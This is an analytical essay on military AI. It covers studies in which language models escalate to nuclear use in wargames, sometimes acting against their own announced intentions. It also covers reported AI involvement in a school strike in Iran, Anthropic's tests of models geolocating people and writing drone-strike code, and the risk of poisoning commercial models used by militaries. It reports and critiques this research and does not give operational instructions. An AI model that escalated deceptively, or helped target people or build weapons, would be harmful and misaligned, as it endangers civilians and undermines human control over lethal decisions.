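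The wording of the prompt matters. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the scenario without an initial incident, using Mistral-7B, a small model. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57% and the model no longer launched nuclear attacks. Lowering the model's temperature from 1 to nearly 0, which makes its choice of words less random, reduced the score by 48%.

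Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment covers one model and does not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. The score also measures the model and its instructions together. If 50 words of instructions can more than halve it, a careless or aggressive user could presumably raise it just as easily.

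### The 95% figure

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne's study of February 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention, and both sides moved at the same time.

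In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side crossed what Payne calls the threshold of tactical nuclear use. Claude crossed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the game's random accidents escalated a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

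These results depend heavily on the rules of the game. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins, so the rules penalize restraint. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models. Some of the prompts also strongly encouraged escalation. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, the prompt included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations."

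The models were also playing characters. The profile of one of the two leaders describes him as dramatic, unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, so a model that writes aggressive moves for him may simply be following its instructions well. Payne answers that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently given the same profiles, so the profiles can't explain everything. That is a good reply about the differences between models, but it leaves open how much nuclear use the set-up would produce with any player, including a human, and the study has no human games for comparison.

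Payne's ladder places a tactical nuclear strike at level 450 and two threats to destroy cities at levels 850 and 950. If he counted every action at level 450 or above, as his label "450+" suggests, a game could be included in the 95% with nuclear "use" because of a threat alone. Some games may also have reached level 450 by accident, since accidents can turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike, and 86% of the games had at least one accident.

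The most useful finding is probably the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two causes. But anyone who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was in the games with them.

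### How 95% and 2% can both be right

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a very different number in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that works on military decision software for the US government. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend an action from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

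| Study | What the models did | What the percentage counts | Nuclear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight copies of one model interacted for 14 days | Actions | Attacks: 0 to 0.21% for four models, about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Two players competed for up to 40 turns | Games | Tactical threshold crossed in 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues | One model answered one question | Answers | Use: under 2%; threats: 8% to 22% |

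Much of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted 329 turns in total, so an average game contained about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98<sup>31</sup> ≈ 0.47.

A rate that looks very low per answer would produce nuclear use in nearly half of all games. For nuclear use to occur in 95% of games, the rate would have to be about 9% per choice. The real choices were not independent, because one side's strike makes the other's more likely, and the rules, deadlines and accidents could explain much of the remaining gap. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain the gap.

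Jensen and colleagues also found the answers unstable. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The shuffling may explain part of the disagreement. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but the study has no correct answers to check it against.

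### From a role-play to a weapon

None of these results is evidence about missile defence as it now works. The Phalanx gun's software doesn't decide whether to threaten an opponent or make concessions, so a tendency to escalate can't affect what it does. Someone who fears that the gun will shoot down an airliner needs to test it with the radar tracks of airliners. Likewise, an image classifier on a drone may mistake a tractor for a tank, but how GPT-5.2 plays a fictional president isn't evidence of how often that happens.

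Such weapons could include a language model. If engineers used one to turn spoken orders into instructions for a drone, research on how often language models misread orders would apply directly. The crisis games would still be the wrong evidence, because they test what a model recommends to a head of state, whereas the drone's model would only translate orders. If the engineers instead let the model decide when to switch an air-defence system to automatic fire, the games would be more relevant, because that decision involves a risk of escalation.

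Evidence about language models applies most directly to command software. A staff officer who asks a language model for possible responses to an attack is doing something quite like Jensen and colleagues' experiment. But to draw a conclusion about the officer's software, a researcher would have to test the same version of the model with the instructions, documents and tools that the staff really use. Elbaum and Panter's 50 words give us reason to think these details matter. The researcher would also have to observe what officers do with the answers. Officers might ignore a suggested nuclear threat, or the suggestion might make a smaller but still dangerous step look moderate. Rivera and colleagues also worry that people might come to approve the model's advice with so little thought that the model in effect decides.

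A model's behaviour on one nuclear question doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another. In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers on crises, but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. If a model's caution in a crisis doesn't predict its caution about a treaty, it is a poor basis for predicting which bomb the model would suggest for attacking a bridge.

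The finding that models can give different answers to the same question should transfer more easily. This happens partly because software picks their words with some randomness, whether the subject is nuclear war or fuel supplies. A planning staff should therefore expect some variation, though it could reduce this by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness.

Some conclusions about language models might also apply to a much wider range of systems. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by John Emery, which found that among wargames played long before language models existed, heavily computerised ones were more likely to end in nuclear use. One suggested reason is that the computers left out harms of war that are hard to count. Payne similarly suggests that language models lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962. If the cause is that machines of any design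 leave out fear and moral weight, the conclusion would cover rule-based planning programs as well as chatbots. Nobody has shown this, and the cause could equally lie in the games. But the argument is of the right kind, because it is based on a property that the different systems might share. Even then, it would apply only to software that weighs courses of action, and not to a radar-guided gun.

### The strike on the school in Minab

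On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons. Counts of the dead differ. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026) gives 175 to 180, mostly girls aged seven to twelve. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports more than 150. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates 120 children, a figure that may be lower partly because it excludes adults. None of the three attributes its figure to an official American count.

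The United States and Israel at first denied involvement, according to a 3 March Al Jazeera report cited by Baker. American investigators later considered US forces likely responsible. None of these accounts cites a published Pentagon report on the strike. The most detailed information about the investigation comes from the *Los Angeles Times*, as summarised by The Decoder. Albergotti adds information from former officials and unnamed people familiar with the bombing campaign.

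According to these reports, the failure began years before the war. The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to US forces, listed it as a military facility. Somebody later walled it off from the compound and turned it into a school. Baker writes that the DIA had not updated its database since at least 2013. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

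There were other chances to notice the school. The imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to a *New York Times* report that The Decoder cites. It would therefore date from about 2019, the year of the analyst's note, and may already have shown the new walls and separate entrance to anyone who compared it with an older picture. The school was also on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings.

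Albergotti's sources say reviewers normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for a computer-vision comparison of satellite images if something seems odd. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested an image comparison or vetting for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

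The target database's weaknesses are better documented than its role in this strike. The military built it in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office criticised the system in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about these problems, a DIA spokesperson said only, in general terms, that the agency's analysts do thorough work.

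Nothing in this sequence requires a language model. It doesn't require a perception model either.

### Where Claude sat in the Maven Smart System

Many people suspected Claude, Anthropic's model, because it was part of the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that US forces used for targeting in Iran. Maven combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data. Before Maven, operators copied information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Baker, who relies on public demonstrations and training material. In Maven, an operator can turn a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks. The detection then moves from column to column on the screen, like a task on a project-planning board, as people and software take it through the stages of approval.

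Albergotti and Baker agree that Claude handled text. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised relevant documents. Baker describes a layer, added in late 2024, that summarises documents and answers questions in ordinary language. He denies that Claude or any other language model in the system detects targets, combines sensor data or matches weapons to targets.

Other reporting gives Claude a larger role. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Katrina Manson reports a fivefold rise in Maven's daily capacity after the Pentagon added language models, which also implies that the models did more than handle paperwork. Albergotti writes that Maven can suggest targets, but he does not say which part of the system does so.

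These accounts may conflict less than they seem, because "suggest" can mean several things. Suppose an officer asks for all naval facilities near a certain port, and Claude turns the request into a database search and presents the results. A journalist might say that Claude suggested those targets, while an engineer would say that the database supplied them. If Claude also ranked the results by importance, it would have helped choose the targets. The public accounts don't show which of these happened, and none includes evidence that Claude proposed the school.

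Albergotti's sources say the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance from a list US forces have compiled over decades. They say the military's AI is designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets. If they are right, Maven's image recognition may have had as little to do with this strike as Claude did, and blaming computer vision would repeat the mistake of blaming the chatbot.

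### Baker's argument about chatbots

Baker argues that the debate after the strike focused on the wrong system. Members of Congress asked how far the military had relied on AI, and commentators discussed whether Claude had picked the school or could be trusted in combat. In his view, language models have become so prominent that people now treat "artificial intelligence" as another name for them. They therefore used terms from discussions of chatbots, such as "hallucination" and "alignment", to describe a targeting system whose main components are years older. He borrows from the scholar Morgan Ames, who calls a technology "charismatic" when it draws attention towards itself and away from everything around it. Critics of the technology direct attention to it as much as its sellers do.

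Baker is right about the word "hallucination". The target file in Minab already contained a false statement, so no model had to invent one. Even a model that summarised the file accurately would have reported a military facility.

Baker thinks the problem was that the military compressed the kill chain until nobody had time to doubt. By 2024, the Army's stated goal for Maven was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. With the 20 soldiers in its exercises, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Baker believes that slow meetings and arguments between officers used to catch errors, and that Palantir's software removed those meetings and arguments as inefficiencies.

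He supports this with cases that involve no modern AI. During the Kosovo war in 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. CIA analysts had been looking for a Yugoslav supply agency and located it using outdated maps. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database of buildings did not include the change. Each review relied on the one before it. An analyst who phoned headquarters with doubts on the night of the strike could not say exactly what was wrong, and the attack went ahead.

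The Belgrade case closely resembles the reported failure in Minab, and is good evidence that such errors can happen without AI. It is weaker evidence that speed is dangerous, because the mistake lay in the maps, the database and the reviews. Baker has better evidence on speed from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe found that British officers in the air operations centre reconsidered risks more slowly than their American colleagues, and that their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. But they also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so their slower pace may not have been the reason for that record.

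The same difficulty arises in Minab. The building had been on a target list for years and staff had reviewed it several times, so haste on the last day can't explain why the earlier reviews failed. More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the file, for example by searching for the address online.

Baker also overstates his case when he says that the language model "was never what mattered". If language models helped Maven process more targets, they contributed to the speed that he blames. He supports his claim by saying that replacing a model often takes only a simple change of settings. The Pentagon's research chief described the work as much harder. Either way, how easily a model can be replaced doesn't show how much it matters to targeting.

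Baker also objects that any talk of an "AI problem" lets the people who chose to shorten the process, and those who started the war, avoid responsibility for their decisions. This objection would apply however Maven worked, even if Claude had picked every target.

### What each diagnosis would have people fix

We can compare the explanations by asking what would have happened in Minab if the remedy each one implies had already been in place.

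| Suspected cause | Remedy | Likely effect in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Claude invented or misjudged a target | Test the model for false statements and poor judgement | None, if the reported sequence is right |
| Outdated and unconnected databases | Link the analysts' tools to the target database and recheck old entries | Could have put the 2019 note in front of reviewers |
| Too little human review | Make vetting compulsory and train more targeting staff | Could have exposed the error if reviewers searched beyond the file |

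Better databases are the remedy that most closely fits the reported facts. But connecting two databases doesn't ensure that anyone reads the data passed between them, and several reviewers had already left the entry unchanged. Rechecking entries also requires staff. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had become a moribund career field and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. He also said in that report that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

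Some targeting experts want to add more AI. They suggest automatically comparing target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and referring anything suspicious to a person. Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can process far more information than the analysts could. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it. A language model that can read business listings will find a school only if someone has instructed it to look.

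For this proposal, evidence about language models would support a conclusion about targeting, provided that the test matches the job. Researchers could give a model 1,000 old target files, 20 of which describe buildings that have since become schools, clinics or homes. Suppose it flagged 90% of those and 5% of the others. Analysts would then have 67 files to examine closely, 18 with real errors and 49 false alarms, but the model would have missed two buildings that civilians now use. A commander could use that result, but not a score from a simulated nuclear crisis, to decide how many analysts to assign and whether to rely on the check at all.

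Such a test would also need some deliberately false listings, because an enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school on a public map. A match with the map should therefore lead a person to look at the building, rather than automatically remove it from the target list.

Human review takes time, but less of it has to happen during the war than Baker's figure of 72 seconds suggests. If a proper check took 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. That might be too slow for moving targets, but the building in Minab had not moved, and the military had at least seven years to check it.

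## Does the distinction survive when general models read images and write weapons software?

A language model that compares old target files with public maps is doing part of a targeting analyst's job. General models now do narrow work like this, which is a problem for anyone who sorts military AI into kinds. The same model can summarise a report, estimate where a photograph was taken and write the program that steers a drone. If one system can do all these jobs, the warning against applying findings about chatbots to weapons may soon apply to few cases.

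This is the strongest objection to a sharp division, but it treats three different arrangements as one.

### Three ways for a general model to do narrow work

A general model can replace a perception model. For example, an analyst might ask a frontier model what is in a satellite picture instead of using a detector trained on tanks. A general model can also be one part of a larger system, such as the part that turns a spoken order into instructions for other software. Or it can write the narrow software that engineers install on a weapon, in which case the general model plays no part when the weapon is used.

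| Role of the general model | What runs during the mission | What testers need to examine | How a fault would show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a perception model | The general model | Its answers on that task | Case by case, and perhaps not the same way twice |
| Becomes a component | The general model and other software | Its own part and the whole system | Often where one part hands over to another |
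| Writes the software | Only the finished program | The program | In the same way in every copy |

A tracking program can't make up a false statement in mid-flight, whether a person or a general model wrote it. But a mistake in its code will be in every drone that runs the program, and armed forces buy drones by the thousand.

### Finding places and people

The most direct evidence on replacement and on writing software comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published on 10 September 2026. The company tested several of its Claude models, along with Chinese open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

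In one test, the models had to work out where 6,000 photographs from the website Flickr were taken, without searching the web or reading location data. Mythos Preview, the most accurate model, had a median error of 37 km. Anthropic compared this with an earlier study of GeoGuessr, a game in which players try to locate a Street View scene. Players in the top division, the best 0.01%, had a median error of 151 km.

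The comparison is rough because the players and the models saw different images. The players could turn and move around within a scene, which should have helped them, while the models saw photographs from a much wider range of places, not just roads. Anthropic also tested the models on photographs newer than their training data and got similar results, so the models had probably not just memorised the pictures.

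An error of 37 km could tell an intelligence agency which city to search, but it is too large for aiming a missile. Mythos Preview placed only 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests don't cover finding an exact position on a battlefield in near-real time. It compared its models with people and other general models but not with software built only to locate photographs, so the result can't show that a general model would be a better choice than a narrow one.

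A second test used a week of old, anonymised Twitter posts from each of 1,697 people. At least one model reliably placed 135 of them, or 8%, within 1 km of their likely home. Anthropic estimates that 95 of the 135 revealed their location by naming a street, a dormitory or a similar place. The models found another 17 through hints such as slang and sports teams, and the remaining 23 were mostly lucky guesses.

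A third test, on linking different accounts to the same person, used artificial material, and Anthropic treats the scores only as a guide to which models are better. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a typical file of 37,000 words, which a person would need about two and a half hours just to read.

### Writing software for a drone

Anthropic then asked the models to write software that would steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. A marker showed the vehicle in the first camera image, so the software had to follow a target that someone else had chosen. Each model wrote a program, saw how it flew, revised it and tried again. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in total.

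Software written by Opus 5, the best model in this test, hit a parked, conspicuous vehicle in 80% of launches (48 of 60) and a moving one in 47%. The hit rate fell to 8% when the vehicle's colours stood out less from the background, and no model consistently handled camouflage, evasive driving or decoys. Across all settings, Opus 5 scored 20%.

These figures include the launches a model used to find its mistakes, so they measure how well it developed software with very few test flights. The last version of a program may have been considerably better than the average.

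No hardware flew in any of these tests. The simulated pictures were much simpler than real ones, which made some of the work easier, though Anthropic thinks they also made it easier to hide a vehicle. The company tested its own models and uses the results to argue for protecting the democracies' lead in computer chips. Outsiders should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the exact numbers. Still, advertising is unlikely to have been the only aim, because Anthropic chose a test that its best model failed four times out of five.

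Anthropic calls the results a floor because the models worked without the internet or an experienced engineer's help. That is reasonable for the software but less clear for a working weapon, since motors, cameras and radio links fail in ways that a simulation leaves out. Anthropic did not measure how much more a person could achieve with a model than without one.

The results also show how little the word "general" tells us about performance on a given task:

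| Model | Median error on photographs | Hits in the drone test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 1.6% |

The best model at reading photographs was not the best at writing drone software. Results also differed widely between two drone tasks. Sonnet 5's software for dropping a payload on a stationary target came within five metres on 92% of flights, but its software for striking a parked vehicle succeeded in only 5% of launches.

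All the models wrote conventional tracking code for the drone instead of training a perception model. The finished programs belong to one of the oldest kinds of military autonomy, and they have more in common with the control software of the Phalanx gun than with a frontier model like Opus 5.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance and conventional weapons development among the kinds of misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which the company links to Russian espionage, used AI throughout its operations. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. This is Anthropic's account of its own customers, but it shows that a general model can help spread narrow military software without being part of a weapon.

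### The case that the kinds have already merged

Two years before these tests, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that commercial foundation models were already entering surveillance and targeting. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks, and today's frontier models are the most capable of these. In their view, governments worried so much about chatbots helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon that they overlooked intelligence work and the search for targets, where AI was already putting civilians at risk.

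Khlaaf and colleagues argue that the huge amounts of personal data used to train these models could help an armed force or an enemy identify and follow people. They also argue that commercial models give attackers new ways to compromise military systems. An enemy could plant harmful examples in the web pages a model learns from, or practise on a public model until it found a trick that also worked on the military version. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

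The paper's evidence that the merger had already happened was thin. The deadliest examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that Israel used in Gaza, and the paper says that none of them is a foundation model. Most of the other examples are sales material, which shows what companies hope to sell and may be very different from what soldiers use. Microsoft had suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers see a battlefield, the contractor Primer advertised automatic targeting reports, and Scale AI had made a presentation to US special forces.

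Khlaaf and colleagues treat the Israeli systems as a precedent for foundation models. Applying evidence from one kind of system to another requires a shared cause, and they argue that both kinds make error-prone predictions from personal data. An army that fed the same faulty records to a language model could again get bad targets, but no one could infer the language model's error rate from Lavender's.

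Later events have supported their main claim better than their examples did. Claude has since been used in the Maven Smart System, and Anthropic's misuse cases include systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

Their proposal that developers remove personal data from training sets has held up less well. In the Twitter test, Anthropic checked whether the models remembered the data by giving them only the pseudonyms of 185 users. None did better than always guessing New York. The models needed to read the posts, so they mainly used general knowledge about places and the way people talk. Removing personal data from training would do little to prevent that. It could still matter for a model that had memorised facts about a named person, which this check did not cover.

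The worry about attacks is the stronger half of their case, and it depends on the difference between general models and targeting systems. An enemy can practise attacks on a general model by opening an account with its developer, but can't do this with the Phalanx. If a general model writes a weapon's code, though, a corrupted model might leave a flaw in it, which would make the weapon vulnerable even though the model isn't part of it.

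### Testing the use instead of the model

A year later, Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, objected to using general benchmarks, such as sets of puzzles or exam questions, as evidence that such a model is fit for military work. They drew a comparison with aviation, where authorities certify each aircraft design against requirements for its type, and no test exists for vehicles in general. In the same way, they argued, a score on generic tasks can't show that a system will be safe when it selects targets or helps to command troops.

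Even if one general model did every job in an army, the old categories would still be useful, because each job has different acceptable errors and would need its own test. An error of 37 km is acceptable for an analyst using Mythos Preview to narrow down a search, but not for a pilot relying on software to find an airfield.

Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety standard. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a system that beats people on average may still be dangerous. The GeoGuessr comparison is open to this objection because a low median error doesn't show how large the worst errors are. A model that confuses two pubs with the same name may send a search to the wrong continent. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 5 placed a Cape Town pub in Melbourne, partly because it knew of a more famous pub with the same name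 in New Zealand.

They point to a scale that safety engineers use for protective functions, such as an emergency shut-off. The lowest of its four levels allows the function to fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and the strictest allows at most 0.01%. The 80% from the drone test shouldn't be compared with this scale, because missing a target isn't necessarily unsafe. For an attack drone, the relevant function would be something like breaking off the attack when the software has lost its target. Anthropic's published hit rates don't distinguish a crash in an empty field from a strike on the wrong vehicle, so we can't use them to judge how safe the software would be.

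The demand for specific tests can go too far. Anthropic wanted to know what its models might enable other people to do; it wasn't certifying a weapon. A broad test that covers unexpected uses is better for Anthropic's purpose than no test.

### Why the largest models stay off most weapons

Frontier models mostly run in data centres, while a small drone carries a computer that weighs less than a bar of soap. An engineer who wants a large model to guide a weapon must either fit the model on the onboard computer or maintain a link to a server, and both are difficult.

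Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, compared running a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, on a computer of the kind drones carry and on a server. The model has 256 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The drone-type computer took about 2.8 seconds to answer a question about a picture. The server took about 0.8 seconds over a good mobile connection and 3.9 seconds over a poor one, including the time to send the picture. In 2.8 seconds, a car at 50 km/h moves nearly 40 metres.

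Power was less of a problem for such a small model. It used about 26 joules per answer, or roughly 9 watts, as much as an LED bulb. But Azimi and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were right. They also based their connection speeds on an ordinary 4G network, while on a battlefield jamming can cut the link completely.

With larger models, the delay can make a mission fail. In *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models*, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that flew slowly indoors while a model advised it. On a desktop computer, a model with 11 billion parameters answered in 3.3 seconds and the drone completed every mission. On a laptop with too little graphics memory, the same model took 31 seconds, and the success rate fell to 31%.

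They estimate the longest delay that a drone can tolerate by dividing the distance it may stray by its speed:

longest delay = *e* / *v*.

The simulated drone flew at 0.5 metres a second and could stray 2.5 metres, so a model had 5 seconds to answer. At 20 metres a second, with the same margin, it would have an eighth of a second. None of the models tested could answer that quickly, even on the desktop.

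A much smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, kept the success rate at 80% on the laptop. But only about one in six of its answers was in the required format, and the drone's rule-based controller discarded the rest. The controller was therefore probably responsible for much of the success.

The best evidence that these limits are loosening comes from civilian research. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments*, ran models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on a computer weighing about 80 grams. Better software alone had made the models seven to nine times faster. In 91 of 101 real flights, the drones successfully followed spoken-style instructions, such as going to a door, looking for a yellow pillow and then hovering in front of a refrigerator.

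But the model only chose where the drone should go. A conventional planner, running more than 200 times a second, worked out a safe path. Wu and colleagues had also trained their model on about 4 million examples, many of them made for drone navigation. On their own indoor simulation it succeeded in 93% of tasks, against 43% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36% for ChatGPT 5.2, which used the same planner but had no special training. That test favoured the specialised model, and both commercial models now have more capable successors. But the specialised model also won clearly on two sets of outdoor tasks made by other researchers, with 78% against 32% for Gemini on one and 77% against 37% on the other.

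A model that fits on a drone may start out general and become fairly narrow before it works well. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-H*, also gave their small drone model special training. It has a fast mode for guidance and a slower one for describing the scene to an operator. They mixed general pictures and questions into the flight data so that the model would not forget how to describe scenes. None of these drones had to deal with an enemy who was hiding or shooting.

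### What armed forces are buying

The Pentagon still buys specialised machines in large numbers. It ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy after the latest round of a contest for cheap drones (Military Times, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, 2026). It plans to buy about 60,000 from the successful companies (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). Neros says its winning model can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, which is a narrow job much like the one in Anthropic's simulation.

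The orders are good evidence of what armed forces want on a weapon but poor evidence of where its software came from, because a buyer can't tell from a drone's task whether a person or a frontier model wrote the code. Limits on power, delay and connection apply to a model that has to answer during the flight, but not to one that finished its work weeks earlier in a data centre. For the same reason, a contract term that keeps a model in the cloud, as OpenAI's does, would not by itself stop code written by the model from running on a drone.

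### Swarms that take spoken orders

In an intermediate case, a language model is one component of a larger system. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, began a contest worth up to $100 million for software that would let commanders direct fleets of unmanned vehicles. The software would turn voice, text or touch input into what DIU (2026) calls "machine execution".

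OpenAI was supposed to have a small part in the Pentagon's competition for voice-controlled drone swarms. Two of the selected teams had included its open-weights model in their bids, and unnamed people told reporters that the model would only translate commands into digital instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026). It would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials wanted the same limit for generative AI as a whole. But later phases of the contest include finding and attacking targets, and Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the entire project.

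If the limit holds, the language model has a narrow job, though "translation" is an ambiguous word for it. The general who then led the drone programme wanted commanders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. Suppose a commander says, "Watch the bridge until dark and keep away from the houses." The commander or some software must then decide how many drones to send, how close is too close, and whether a barn counts as a house. If the language model makes these decisions, it is planning the mission and not just translating the order, so evidence about how language models plan becomes relevant.

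Scout AI, an American company, openly gives its foundation model, Fury, the larger role. A commander types in a goal, Fury writes a plan for a mixed fleet, and a person approves it, according to Tampa Free Press' *One Voice, Many Machines*. NextGenDefense adds that Fury then monitors the vehicles and changes their tasks when necessary. In the company's demonstration, one drone carried out a strike after a person gave the command, according to the trade site iHLS. It is unclear which software identified the target. This matters because a person can approve a search-and-destroy plan without choosing what the drone will hit.

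Engineers can add a language layer to older software. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* notes that existing systems for controlling unmanned fleets, such as Anduril's Lattice, are not explicitly built around plain language but could support it. Adding or removing this layer would not change how the drones detect and steer.

No one has publicly shown that such swarms work in war. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* calls real military swarming largely unproven in combat and lists jamming, limited bandwidth and weak onboard computers among the obstacles. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the contest was moving ahead with live tests in November 2026 and that the Pentagon plans to publish results only when it is over. Until then, there is no published figure for how often the software gets an order wrong.

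### Which differences are fading

A system's job is becoming a less reliable guide to the kind of software it uses. Software that found things in pictures used to be a perception model, and software that steered a weapon followed rules engineers had written or was trained for that purpose. Now a frontier model can read the picture or write the steering program, and a small navigation model may be a general one with extra training. The difference in size between general and specialized models is also shrinking, at least for drones that have a few seconds to decide where to go next.

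As a result, some findings about frontier models now bear directly on weapons. If a new model is much better at writing control software, people who worry about cheap guided drones should pay attention, even though the model itself will never run on a drone. The finding applies to the drone because researchers measured the same skill that was used to write its software.

The distinction has faded least in the software that runs when the weapon acts. One drone might follow a marked vehicle using tracking code that Opus 5 wrote, while another uses a small vision-language model on board. Engineers can read the first drone's code, replay a flight and normally get the same result. They can test it much like older software, although camouflage may defeat it. The second drone may respond to a sign on a wall or the wording of an order, so its testers have far more to try. With either design, a person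 or the machine could choose the vehicle.

Khlaaf and colleagues want armed forces to be able to trace every part of a military system back to its source. Code from a general model makes that harder, because an investigator who recovered the first drone after a bad strike might find only ordinary-looking software, with no sign of which model wrote it or what instructions the model had received.

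## How has the confusion affected rules and contracts, and would more exact terms help?

The maker of a general model often can't see how an armed force uses it, so the maker has to rely on a contract to limit that use. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over such limits. The product was a language model, but the limit that drew the most attention concerned autonomous weapons.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

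The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce either limit technically, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model after delivering it.

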